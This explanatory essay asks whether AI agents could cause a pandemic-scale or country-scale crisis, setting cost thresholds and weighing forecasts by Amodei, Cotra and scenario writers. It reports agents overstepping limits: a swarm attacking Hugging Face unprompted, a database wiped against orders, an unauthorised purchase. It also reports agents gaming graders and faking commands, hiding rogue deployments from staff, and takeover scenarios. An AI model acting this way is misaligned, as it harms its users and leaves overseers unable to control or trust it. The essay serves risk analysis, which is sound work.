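# Could AI agents cause a pandemic-scale or country-scale crisis within a few years?

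## What counts as a pandemic-scale or country-scale crisis

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that works on a task over many steps using tools, such as a web browser, a terminal (a window for typing commands) or an online account. While a chatbot only produces an answer, an agent built on the same model can also book a flight, run code or send an email. Companies sell agents to the public and use them in their own work. Researchers disagree about how much damage agents could do within the next few years, whether directed by people or acting on their own.

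A crisis can be very large without human extinction or superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything), which are the focus of much of the debate about AI risk. COVID-19 killed well under one percent of humanity, but schools and borders still closed around the world. Judging whether AI agents could cause a crisis of that size, or a national emergency in a single country, requires first a measure of size and then a way to tell when agents are the cause.

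### Agents, swarms and where they run

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives the everyday example of an agent that manages someone's email. The agent can read, send and delete messages, download attachments, view the calendar, search the internet and open the user's files. Most of these abilities carry some risk. For example, the agent could attach a confidential file to a reply or delete mail that the user needs. Stix and colleagues point out that it doesn't need internet access or the ability to delete messages, since it can answer and archive mail without them.

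Suppose a firm gives every employee such an agent, and the agents divide up incoming complaints and share notes on what the firm has promised each customer. These agents form a swarm, which is a group of agents that work at the same time and share information or divide the work. The swarm can handle far more mail than one agent could, but a single wrong note can lead the agents to repeat the same mistake to every customer.

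Who can stop an agent depends partly on where it runs. If a company hosts the model on its own servers, it can close the account of anyone who abuses it. It can't do this with an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and run the model on their own machines. Criminals often use a botnet instead of their own machines. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers under one controller, and the computers' owners usually don't know about it.

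### COVID-19 as the yardstick

The World Health Organization (WHO) measures the COVID-19 pandemic's toll in excess deaths, which are deaths from all causes above the number that past trends would predict. WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) estimates 22.1 million excess deaths from 2020 to 2023, or one in 360 of the world's roughly 8 billion people (0.28%). Countries reported 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths in the same period. The worst year was 2021, when 10.4 million more people died than expected, an increase of 17.9%. An older WHO estimate for 2020 and 2021 alone was 14.9 million, which Medical Xpress (2022) reported as about one person in 500.

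Part of the gap between 22.1 and 7.0 million comes from poor record-keeping, and part from people who died of other conditions because hospitals could not treat them. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals or the power supply would kill mostly in this indirect way, and hardly any death certificates would mention it. Excess deaths are therefore the right count for such a crisis, even though the total is not known until years later.

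The economic loss is harder to measure because it depends on what would have happened without the pandemic. Gopinath (2022), in *A Disrupted Global Recovery*, an article for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), put it at close to $13.8 trillion through 2024, compared with pre-pandemic forecasts. Spread over five years, that is about $2.8 trillion a year, a little under 3% of world output. This was a projection made just before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The IMF (2023) later found that world output in 2023 was still 3.4%, or about $3.6 trillion, below the path forecast before the pandemic, but the war and extreme weather had added to the shortfall, and nobody could cleanly separate their effects from those of the virus. The IMF called the pandemic the largest shock to the world economy in 75 years.

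Monetary measures also leave out much of the harm, because poverty and lost schooling barely show up in a year's output. Gopinath reported that about 70 million more people were in extreme poverty in 2021 than earlier trends implied, and that pupils in low- and middle-income countries lost 93 more days to nationwide school closures than pupils in rich ones.

Thresholds for "pandemic-scale" can only be rough, so round numbers somewhat below COVID-19's toll are enough. A crisis qualifies if, within a few years, it causes about 10 million excess deaths (one person in 800), costs about a tenth of one year's world output, or shuts down ordinary life in most countries for months. World output in 2025 was $118 trillion, according to the World Bank data in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World*, so a tenth is about $12 trillion. COVID-19 passed all three thresholds, but meeting one should be enough,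 because different disasters do different kinds of harm. An engineered disease would show up first in deaths, and an attack on computer networks in lost output and closed services, so requiring 10 million deaths would exclude most cyber scenarios.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI safety, calls a risk "catastrophic" when it affects roughly 10% of the world's population and recovery remains possible. COVID-19 easily reaches 10% if having a school closed counts as being affected, but falls far short if only deaths count.

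### One country in crisis

A national emergency is hard to define, but it has two recognisable signs. The first is that electricity, water, hospital care, payments or communications fail for a large part of the population, and for longer than backup generators and cash on hand can cover, say a week or more. The second is economic damage, and how serious that is depends heavily on the size of the country.

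Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica in October 2025. The World Bank (2025), working with the Inter-American Development Bank, estimated the physical damage at $8.8 billion, equal to 41% of the country's output in 2024. That implies a yearly output of about $21.5 billion. The United States produced $29.18 trillion in the same year. So:

- Jamaica: $8.8 billion ÷ $21.5 billion = 41%
- United States: $8.8 billion ÷ $29,180 billion = 0.03%

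The same bill is a national catastrophe in one place and barely visible in the accounts of the other. Turned round, the sum is just as striking. Damage worth 41% of American output would be $12 trillion, which is the pandemic-scale threshold for the entire world. (Destroyed buildings are not the same thing as lost production, so the percentage is a measure of weight and does not mean that Jamaica's economy shrank by 41%. The World Bank expected the wider economic losses, which its figure leaves out, to be larger still.)

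A loss of about 5% of a year's output is a reasonable threshold for a "country-scale" crisis. For comparison, the IMF's figures for 2023 put output 4.2% below the pre-pandemic path in China and more than 6.5% below it on average in low-income countries. For Jamaica, 5% is about $1.1 billion. For the United States, it is about $1.5 trillion, far more than any cyberattack so far has cost. A small country could therefore suffer a country-scale crisis from an event that a large country would treat as ordinary crime.

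### Putting dollar figures on the scenarios

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (November 2025) is an unusual attempt to estimate how much harm AI agents might do. Loss of control here means, broadly, that people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. Stix and colleagues read 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and kept the 12 with outcomes concrete enough to estimate the harm. They then sorted events into three grades. "Deviation" covers minor harm that is easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can eventually contain it, perhaps with great difficulty or expense. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and total, as in human extinction.

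The line between the first two grades is $1.4 billion. It comes from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost $1 billion or more. Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation. It is a low bar for the United States, where it equals about 0.005% of yearly output, a thousandth of the 5% line, but in Jamaica it would be about 6.5%.

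Four of the 12 scenarios end in extinction. The other eight are all "bounded":

| Scenario | How Stix and colleagues sized it | Estimate | Share of 2025 world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI hacks financial systems and steals money | The story says "billions of dollars" | $3 billion | 0.003% |
| AI-written email makes people more anxious | Medical costs if 1% more US adults had an anxiety disorder | $6.3 billion a year | 0.005% |
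| AI grid controllers cause blackouts | 5–15% of US and EU electricity demand unmet for three months | $2.26 trillion | 1.9% |
| Military AI sets off a US–China conflict | Two estimates for a clash over Taiwan | $5.5 trillion | 4.6% |
| Security AI locks US administrators out | Two hurricanes, scaled up to the whole country | $13.3 trillion | 11% |
| AI helps terrorists release biological weapons | Two estimates of the cost of COVID-19 | $14.4 trillion | 12% |
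| People shut down an automated economy | The Great Depression's fall in output | $16.7 trillion | 14% |
| AI releases a highly lethal virus | 25–35% of humanity dies, at $50,000 a life | $120 trillion | 101% |

Four of the eight scenarios pass the $12 trillion mark, but the figures are not very reliable because each is the cost of an event that Stix and colleagues chose as a comparison. The source for the sixth scenario says only that the weapons throw "the world into chaos". Stix and colleagues assumed that this meant a pandemic like COVID-19, so their estimate is similar to the cost of COVID-19. They do not estimate how likely any of the scenarios is.

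The damage estimate for the lockout scenario depends heavily on how it is calculated. Hurricane Maria did damage equal to 87% of Puerto Rico's yearly output in 2017, and applying that percentage to the whole United States gives the upper figure of $25.4 trillion. The lower figure, scaled up from Hurricane Sandy, is $1.28 trillion. The simple average of the two is $13.3 trillion. A geometric mean is at least as defensible for a range this wide, and it gives $5.7 trillion, less than half the pandemic threshold.

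The rows also measure different costs. The lethal virus row includes only deaths, valued at $50,000 each, while the COVID-like pandemic row includes only lost output. At $50,000 a life, COVID-19's 22.1 million excess deaths would come to $1.1 trillion, a thirteenth of the lost output in the table.

The paper also shows smaller signs of haste. The blackout calculation gives $0.82 billion, but the correct result is $0.82 trillion. A footnote gives the lowest scenario cost as $30 billion, but the table lists one at $3 billion. The paper also uses the same dollar figure for severity and persistence (how hard the harm is to stop), even though it plots them on separate axes. The authors acknowledge this shortcut and invite others to find a better method. Their estimates are useful for distinguishing billions of dollars in harm from trillions, but for little else.

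### What makes a crisis the work of agents

The same blackout could have different causes. It could be misuse, in which a person deliberately directs an AI system to do harm. It could be a malfunction or accident, in which nobody wants the harm and the agents do only what they have permission to do, but a fault or a bad instruction makes the result disastrous. Such accidents can happen without AI, as when a faulty CrowdStrike security update crashed computers around the world in 2024. Or the blackout could be caused by rogue agents, which act outside what their developer or user authorised, whatever the motive.

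Small cases of the last kind have already happened. Stix and colleagues cite a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing, and OpenAI's agent Operator, which bought something when the user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. Both mistakes were easy to fix, and they class both only as deviation. Neither case required the agent to have goals of its own. Leaving motive out of the definition is practical because investigators can usually establish what an agent did and what it had permission to do, but often not why it did it.

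Researchers classify the causes differently. Grey and Segerie list misuse, misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with what people intended) and systemic risks that arise from AI's spread through society, and they treat accidents as making all three worse. Stix and colleagues separate misalignment from "pure malfunctions", which they argue would continue even if someone solved misalignment. The causes can also combine. For example, a criminal might misuse agents to rob one bank, and the agents might then go rogue and keep going after the robbery.

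Saying that agents "caused" a crisis can mean two things. In the strong sense, the crisis would not have happened without them, or would have stayed far smaller. An example is an attack that works only because ten thousand agents each adapt to a different victim on the same night. In the weak sense, the agents only helped, as when a gang uses them to write fraudulent emails that its members could have written themselves in another week.

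Many cases will fall in between, because agents can make a disaster more likely without being strictly needed for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a man-made pandemic is 1% without agents and 1.5% with them. A third of such pandemics would then be due to agents, but nobody could tell whether a particular outbreak was one of them. Similarly, WHO's total for excess deaths is meaningful even where nobody can tell which individual deaths belong to it. The weak sense is much easier to meet, and as agents take over more ordinary computer work, it will fit almost any large crime, just as nearly every fraud today involves a telephone.

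## The case that slightly better agents would be enough

By late 2026, AI agents had broken into companies and worked together in large numbers without causing a national emergency. Some people close to the technology think slightly more capable agents could cause one. The best known is Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he warned that within 6–12 months a swarm of agents might be capable of "taking over the entire internet" with a persistent botnet, and that the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars. He expects greater damage after that if AI becomes more powerful without proper guardrails.

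The essay came out on 12 September 2026, so the window runs from March to September 2027. Amodei wrote it to argue that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman, who runs the rival company OpenAI, agreed within hours that the industry needs to slow down, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*. In the reply that Franzen quotes, Altman does not mention the botnet forecast.

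### Amodei's argument, premise by premise

Amodei starts from an incident in July 2026. During a hacking test at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to message each other, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Nobody had told them to attack it. Amodei concedes that the economic damage was minimal, but he thinks a more capable swarm that was equally willing to break rules could have caused a catastrophe.

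Spelled out, the argument has seven premises:

1. Agents sometimes band together and attack targets that nobody gave them. (Argued, from the July incident.)
2. This can happen at any leading AI company. (Argued, from milder incidents elsewhere, including at Anthropic.)
3. AI is improving faster and faster, because AI now helps to build its successors. (Argued.)
4. Six to twelve months of such progress could turn the July swarm into one able to take over the internet. (Assumed.)
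5. Agents will be about as prone to misbehave then as they were in July. (Assumed.)
6. The swarm could escape its developer's control and keep its hold on the hijacked machines while people tried to remove it. (Assumed.)
7. It would use those machines in ways that cost hundreds of billions of dollars. (Assumed.)

Sabin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that Amodei gave few specifics about how the takeover would unfold, which is what most of the assumed premises are about.

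The evidence that agents misbehave is strong, but most of the public cases come from OpenAI. Franzen describes agents that left about 18,000 posts on a little-used German programmers' wiki, under more than 3,700 identities, to trade answers and ways around their restrictions. Investigators found OpenAI agents behaving similarly on at least ten other websites. They also linked OpenAI agents to hundreds of malicious packages uploaded in May to RubyGems, a public library of code, although RubyGems had not confirmed the link by mid-September. So the July attack was not an isolated event at OpenAI. For the rest of the industry, Amodei relies on incidents that he himself calls less severe. Anthropic's account of its own failures is still useful evidence, since a company has little reason to exaggerate them.

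Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could hardly write one sensible line of code four years earlier and now write most of the code at the leading AI companies. That is very fast progress, but its speed alone does not show when agents will be able to control machines all over the world. The timing also depends on how much more capability that takes than breaking into one company, which Amodei's forecast does not estimate.

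Existing botnets give some idea of that distance. *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* ("How frightening is the 'botnet' Amodei speaks of?"), by the Chinese technology column 字母榜 (2026), reports that in March 2026 American, German and Canadian authorities moved against four botnets that had together infected more than 3 million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers. The operators rented out the devices and used them to launch hundreds of thousands of attacks, but the internet kept working. A botnet of one billion devices would be more than 300 times as large as all four together, but still only part of the internet.

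The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued for the premise about escape in an interview with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, asking whether there is really no computing power anywhere as poorly protected as Hugging Face's servers (Patel 2026, *Ajeya Cotra*). A swarm could settle on the weakest machines it found and keep backups in case people discovered some of them. This makes a lasting foothold somewhere on the internet plausible. It supports the claim about the whole internet much less, because most machines are better protected and a swarm would also need a great deal of computing power to run.

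Whether agents remain as prone to misbehaving depends partly on what companies do. The July agents were running with reduced safeguards because OpenAI wanted to measure their full hacking ability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) argues that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small". He reports that Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have the same access as employees. He evidently does not think the takeover is inevitable, and he gives no probability for it.

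### What a quieter swarm could do

Cotra works on loss-of-control risks at METR, an organisation that tests AI models independently of their makers. She and two colleagues spent six days investigating the July attack. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) called the attack a major warning shot, an event that reveals a danger before it does serious harm. She had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately, but found more than a thousand cooperating. Some risked failing their own task to help the group. The agents already knew how to cheat on the test, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn how to fool the program that graded them. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent pretended to run one command while running another.

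Cotra was also struck by the change from half a year earlier, when the typical known case was a single agent that edited a test so that its own program would pass. Compared with those cases, she wrote, the July attack felt more than 50% of the way to a full AI takeover. That figure is her impression of distance, not a probability, and nobody has an agreed scale to check it against.

Cotra's most important point is that a small change could have made the incident much worse. The agents made almost no effort to hide from people. On 19 July some of them gained administrator rights on the OpenAI computers they were running on, so conspicuously that security staff quickly shut them down. Cotra told Patel that this carelessness may have come from what the agents had read. A paper about the test described an automated grader, so they worked on deceiving the grader. If it had described human reviewers,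 the same agents might have read the staff's messages for signs of alarm and warned each other to keep quiet. She doubts that this would have been any harder than what they did. If she is right, a more dangerous swarm might not require better models.

A slightly more capable swarm could set up what Cotra calls a rogue deployment, a group of agents that no employee started and nobody monitors, running on the company's computers. The July agents each had a fixed budget, and she thinks they lacked the permissions to launch more agents, at least in the week she studied. She considers it "quite likely" that agents will be able to create a hidden rogue deployment within six months, or by about March 2027, unless companies improve their security dramatically. In her scenario, 100 to 10,000 hidden agents recruit each new model the company trains, or tamper with its training data to make it loyal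 to them.

Employees might easily miss this. They keep handing more work to agents, and agents make so many odd mistakes that one more would not look like sabotage. Cotra's team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read the July transcripts, and she says they had no real protection against the model lying to them. Later agents may also erase their logs or stop reasoning in English, so the July attack might be the clearest warning anyone gets.

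Amodei fears a disaster that the whole world would notice within a year, while Cotra describes a foothold inside one company that could stay hidden for much longer. The foothold alone would not close a hospital or cut off anyone's electricity, but it would become dangerous to everyone else as the company, and then governments and armies, came to depend on systems the hidden agents had compromised. Her six-month estimate covers only the foothold. She also says she lacks the expertise and inside knowledge to judge the companies' security fully, which is a serious gap because the difficulty of setting up a rogue deployment depends on that security.

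### A few suppliers may be enough

A swarm could do damage worldwide without controlling the whole internet, because much of the world's computing depends on a fairly small number of software companies. Customers' computers often install these companies' updates automatically, so an attacker who takes over one supplier can reach thousands of its customers at once. The CrowdStrike failure of 2024 was an accident, but it showed how far a single bad update can spread.

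Rahul Madduluri, co-founder and technology chief of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that swarms could already do "many billions" of dollars in damage, and that breaking into a few widely used software providers would be enough for a global impact. Jack Nelson, head of security at the software company Ivanti, said that a swarm "does not need to be perfect to be dangerous". He thinks that thousands of agents making passable decisions at machine speed could cause meaningful disruption. (Both companies sell security products, so their staff know these attacks well but also have something to gain from customers' fear of them.)

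Some simple arithmetic supports Nelson. Suppose that each attempt to break into a supplier has a 1% chance of success. These numbers are invented, but they show the effect of scale:

- Ten attempts: the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%.
- 700 attempts: the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or about 99.9%, and on average seven succeed.

The calculation works only if the attempts are independent, and attempts by copies of one model are not. Patel says the copies are "like one guy, really", because they are likely to think alike in the same situation. If one copy overlooks a weakness, the others may well overlook it too, and in the extreme case 700 attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. A swarm of several different models would partly avoid this problem.

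There are early signs that agents can attack software with a very wide reach. If investigators are right, agents uploaded the malicious packages in May 2026 to RubyGems, which supplies code that programmers build into their own products. The result was nothing like a global crisis. Sabin also reports that researchers at the security firm Calif used AI models to help build a worm that could take over accounts on the Chinese messaging app WeChat and spread itself to each victim's contacts. People directed that work, so it is better evidence for misuse than for rogue agents.

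The supplier argument is more plausible than a takeover of the entire internet because it requires a few successes instead of millions. But even after agents get into a supplier, the harm depends on how many customers install the bad update before someone notices and how quickly they can restore their systems. Neither Madduluri nor Nelson gave figures for these.

### How bad is "hundreds of billions"?

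Amodei's figure is far below the threshold for a pandemic-scale crisis. Taken literally, "hundreds of billions" means between $200 billion and $900 billion. The table compares both ends of that range with the two thresholds, a tenth of world output and 5% of one country's output.

| Threshold | Size | $200 billion as a share of it | $900 billion as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic-scale | $12 trillion | 1.7% | 7.5% |
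| Country-scale, if all the damage falls on the United States | $1.5 trillion | 13% | 60% |
| Country-scale, if all the damage falls on a $4 trillion economy | $200 billion | 100% | 450% |

Even $900 billion would not be a country-scale loss for the United States. A $4 trillion economy would reach the 5% threshold with $200 billion of damage, which is all of the lower figure but less than a quarter of the upper one. Only a handful of economies are larger than $4 trillion, and smaller ones would reach the threshold with less damage. An attack on the whole internet would presumably spread the damage across countries. If every country lost the same share of its output, that share would be between 0.2% and 0.8%, well short of 5%. The damage would have to double four to six times to reach $12 trillion. Amodei expects it to keep growing as AI improves, but he does not say how fast.

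The figure also seems too small for the event he describes. The world produces about $320 billion of goods and services a day, so $900 billion is less than three days' output. If the loss of the internet stopped only a tenth of production, the cost would pass $900 billion in about four weeks. A takeover that shut down the internet for months would probably be a pandemic-scale crisis whatever the exact cost, because it would halt ordinary life in most countries.

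"Taking over" probably means something milder. The owner of a hijacked camera or router can usually keep using it. A botnet that leaves most machines working could plausibly cost hundreds of billions of dollars through theft, extortion and repairs. That would make it by far the most expensive cyberattack in history, but much less costly than COVID-19. A much less expensive attack could still cause a country-scale crisis if it knocked out one country's hospitals, electricity or payments for a week or more.

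### What would count against the view by September 2027

Amodei's forecast is about what a swarm *could* do, so it might be right even if the internet gets through September 2027 unharmed. But three findings would count against it.

The most direct evidence would come from testing the best unreleased models, with their safeguards turned off, on a sealed-off copy of a large network defended by people. If the agents broke in but lost control of the machines within days, they would still be unable to maintain a persistent botnet. The evaluators that Amodei wants inside every leading AI company would be well placed to run such a test and publish the result.

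Criminals and governments provide a second test, because they have strong reasons to use such an ability if it exists. Sabin reports that both already use swarms to automate attacks, and that some attackers switched to open models after running into Claude's safeguards. If by September 2027 the largest botnets still consist of a few million devices, and no attack by agents has cost more than about $10 billion, the forecast would look badly overstated. This would not refute it, since attackers mostly use public models, which Patel put about six months behind those companies use internally.

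The third would be slower progress in hacking ability, since Amodei's dates depend on AI continuing to accelerate. But if companies held their models back, as he urges, we would learn little from a calm year about what would have happened otherwise.

Cotra's view is harder to test, because a successful rogue deployment would be hidden. An audit that finds nothing is strong evidence against one only if the audit would probably have detected it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a company has hidden agents on its computers. If an audit with an 80% chance of detecting them finds nothing, that estimate should fall to 17%. If the audit had a 10% chance of detecting them, the estimate should fall only to 47%.

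## Scenarios that depend on fast capability growth, and how fast it is

Amodei's warning assumes that AI progress is accelerating because AI now helps build its successors. Some forecasters expect the largest risks to arrive once AI does most AI research, because each improvement in AI would then speed up the next.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that AI companies are not on track to instill the aims they intend in an AI system that does research better than any human. If a system with the wrong aims then built its own successors, people would be in an extremely bad position. They add that China could probably steal the training recipe, and maybe the model too. Speed is also a danger in itself, because if research runs four times as fast, a year's progress arrives in three months, but passing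 a law or securing a hospital's network takes as long as before.

Three written scenarios put dates on this process.

### AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, follow a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose models help to build each other.

| Date | Capability assumed | Speed of progress in AI methods, compared with no AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Agents run errands and write code, but unreliably | No figure |
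| Early 2026 | Agent-1 codes and hacks well, and could give terrorists substantial help with a bioweapon | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human research engineers, and might survive and copy itself if it escaped | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 codes better than any person, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it | 4 times |

A speed of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The speed includes only progress from better methods, which is about half of AI progress. The rest comes from more computing power.

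In the scenario "AI 2027", copies of an AI called Agent-3 do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Research runs only four times as fast, because coding was just one of the things holding it back and Agent-3 is still weak at deciding which experiments are worth running. Even so, AI outdoes people at every task by the end of 2027. China steals Agent-2, an earlier model, in February of that year, and the story later splits into a "race" ending and a more hopeful "slowdown" ending.

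Some of the abilities that could cause a pandemic-scale or country-scale crisis appear early in the story. Agent-1 can already help to design a bioweapon, and Agent-2 might be able to operate outside the company. The faster research mainly shortens the time to respond, since Agent-3 arrives only two months after Agent-2.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's team trust their forecast much more up to the end of 2026 than after it. They think the events they forecast for 2027 could happen up to five times slower or faster, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years. When they published the scenario, 2027 was their most likely year for AI to match people in all areas, but their median estimates were later.

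### Clymer's two years

Clymer, in *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, tells a faster and far deadlier story. Joshua Clymer is an AI safety researcher, and he says plainly that it isn't a prediction. He doesn't expect AI to progress this fast, but he finds the story "disturbingly plausible". His fictional company is OpenEye:

- **February 2025:** A model named U2 can use a computer, but it is still a specialised tool.
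- **October 2025:** Its successor, U3, writes almost all of OpenEye's code. People still choose which ideas to pursue.
- **Around the turn of the year:** U3 is like a top researcher working at 10 times human speed, and OpenEye runs the equivalent of a thousand of them. Within weeks the speed rises to 20 times, and then to 100 times.
- **March 2026:** U3 has been hiding its aims. It secretly takes control of OpenEye's data centres and then spreads to other countries.
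- **Mid-2026:** U3 tricks the United States and China into a war, and engineered pathogens appear in 30 cities.
- **January 2027:** Only 3% of humanity is still alive.

The plot depends on the jump from 10 to 100 times human speed, because everything that follows requires an AI that no person can understand or outwit. Clymer admits that his guesses about that part are probably "wildly off". (The dates also don't add up. The war starts in July 2026, but the pathogens appear in June, two weeks after the war began.)

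The story was roughly right about code. Amodei reports that AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies. But the best estimate for one of these companies is that AI is now improving about twice as fast, far short of a hundred times.

### The Rogue Replication Timeline

The *Rogue Replication Timeline* branches off from *AI 2027* in mid-2026. It is about AI systems that copy themselves to new machines and run without human oversight. It calls all of them "rogue AIs", even though many still follow the instructions people originally gave them.

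- **Early 2026:** A company develops the first AI that could do this.
- **Mid-2026:** Someone releases an open-weight model that is just as capable. People send out copies, often with some cryptocurrency to get started.
- **November 2026:** About 100,000 instances are running. Of these, 70% try to earn money, 20% fight cyberwars for governments, 7% have miscellaneous goals and 3% want to cause destruction. They hack about as well as human professionals, and most of their attacks on power grids and water plants fail.
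- **Early 2027:** China steals Agent-2, and the United States sends its own copies into cyberwarfare. Agent-2 leaks onto the black market and replaces most of the older rogue AIs. There are now about 1 million.
- **Mid-2027:** The number reaches 1.7 million, and terrorists are using Agent-2 to develop a pathogen.
- **August 2027:** An engineered pandemic breaks out, either from the terrorists' work or from careless research.
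- **October 2027:** A much more capable model, Agent-4, escapes from OpenBrain.

Even the small destructive group would include about 3,000 instances in November 2026. The population grows tenfold between then and April 2027, which implies that it doubles every six or seven weeks.

Three of these dates have passed. The scenario was fairly accurate about hacking, since OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July 2026. It was wrong about how far AIs would spread. By early December 2026, nobody had publicly reported even a small population of AIs that copied itself and paid for its own computers, let alone 100,000. The July agents ran on OpenAI's machines, within budgets OpenAI had set. A few rogue copies could be running unnoticed, but the scenario also includes a brief public panic and governments rushing to hunt the copies down, and both would be hard to miss.

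This failure is stronger evidence against the scenario's dates than against its mechanism. The spread starts when someone releases an open-weight model that can keep itself running without its makers. Replication experiments can test whether any current model could do this. If such a release came in mid-2027 and the rest of the schedule stayed the same, the pandemic would begin around August 2028.

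### What the time horizon measures

Each of these stories needs AI that can complete long pieces of work without help. The best-known measure of this is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals attempt more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. The curve can be written as:

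chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. If h is 40 hours and k is 1 (an invented value), the agent succeeds on 80% of 10-hour tasks and 20% of 160-hour tasks.

The hours describe how hard a task is for a person, not how long the agent works alone. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. Also, not every task at the horizon has even odds of success. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, and of the tasks close to that length, it always completed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

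METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of tasks that models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In the data behind METR's original chart (METR, 2026), that length doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025.

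Growth this fast has surprised people who follow it closely. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year and gave a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. By March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already felt "much too conservative" (Cotra, 2026). A work week is about 40 hours, so the outcome is near the top of her range.

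The next table starts from one work week in November 2026 and extends both growth rates.

| Date | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | 2 weeks | 1.5 weeks |
| September 2027 | 7 weeks | 2.7 weeks |
| December 2027 | 12 weeks | 3.6 weeks |
| November 2028 | 2 years | 11 weeks |

*AI 2027* suggested that by March 2027 AI might succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person years, if the trend kept speeding up. On the current trend, AI would by then succeed 50% of the time on tasks that take a person two weeks. Even very fast exponential growth therefore falls far short of the scenario, unless it speeds up enormously within four months.

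### How much to trust the trend

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizon itself. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. At the current growth rate, an error that size would shift the dates in the table by about four months.

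Long tasks are the weakest part of the data. As of January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. In May it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. The November update added much longer tasks, but METR estimated their human times too.

Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. For example, Sol extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. Sol's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such cases.

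A doubling of the time horizon also doesn't always mean the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026) studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the early growth less impressive, but it hardly affects recent growth, because difficulty rises steadily with task length above half an hour.

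A more serious objection is that the tasks don't resemble most work. METR's tasks have clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in November METR also tried tasks that call for judgment, and the models did much worse. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, they produced none that its staff found useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

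In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam estimates the gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and in real work. He compares estimates in the style of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At 80% success, the chart-based time horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so AI's performance in real work would trail the benchmark by about 18 months even if it improved just as fast. Naam finds that it improves more slowly, so the gap is growing.

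Hacking resembles METR's tasks more than most work does. An agent usually knows at once whether a break-in worked, and companies can train models on problems with such clear results. The gap in judgment is therefore less reassuring about cyberattacks than about AI research. It may still matter for keeping a botnet alive for months, since that requires anticipating defenders' next moves.

### Does AI already speed up AI research?

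The strongest evidence that capability growth is accelerating comes from METR's 11-week study of Anthropic's internal data, which included interviews with staff. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports the main figures in *前OpenAI研究员改口* ("Former OpenAI researcher changes his tune", 2026). Before October 2025, Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on an index that combines many tests. Since then they have gained about 29 points a year, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9.

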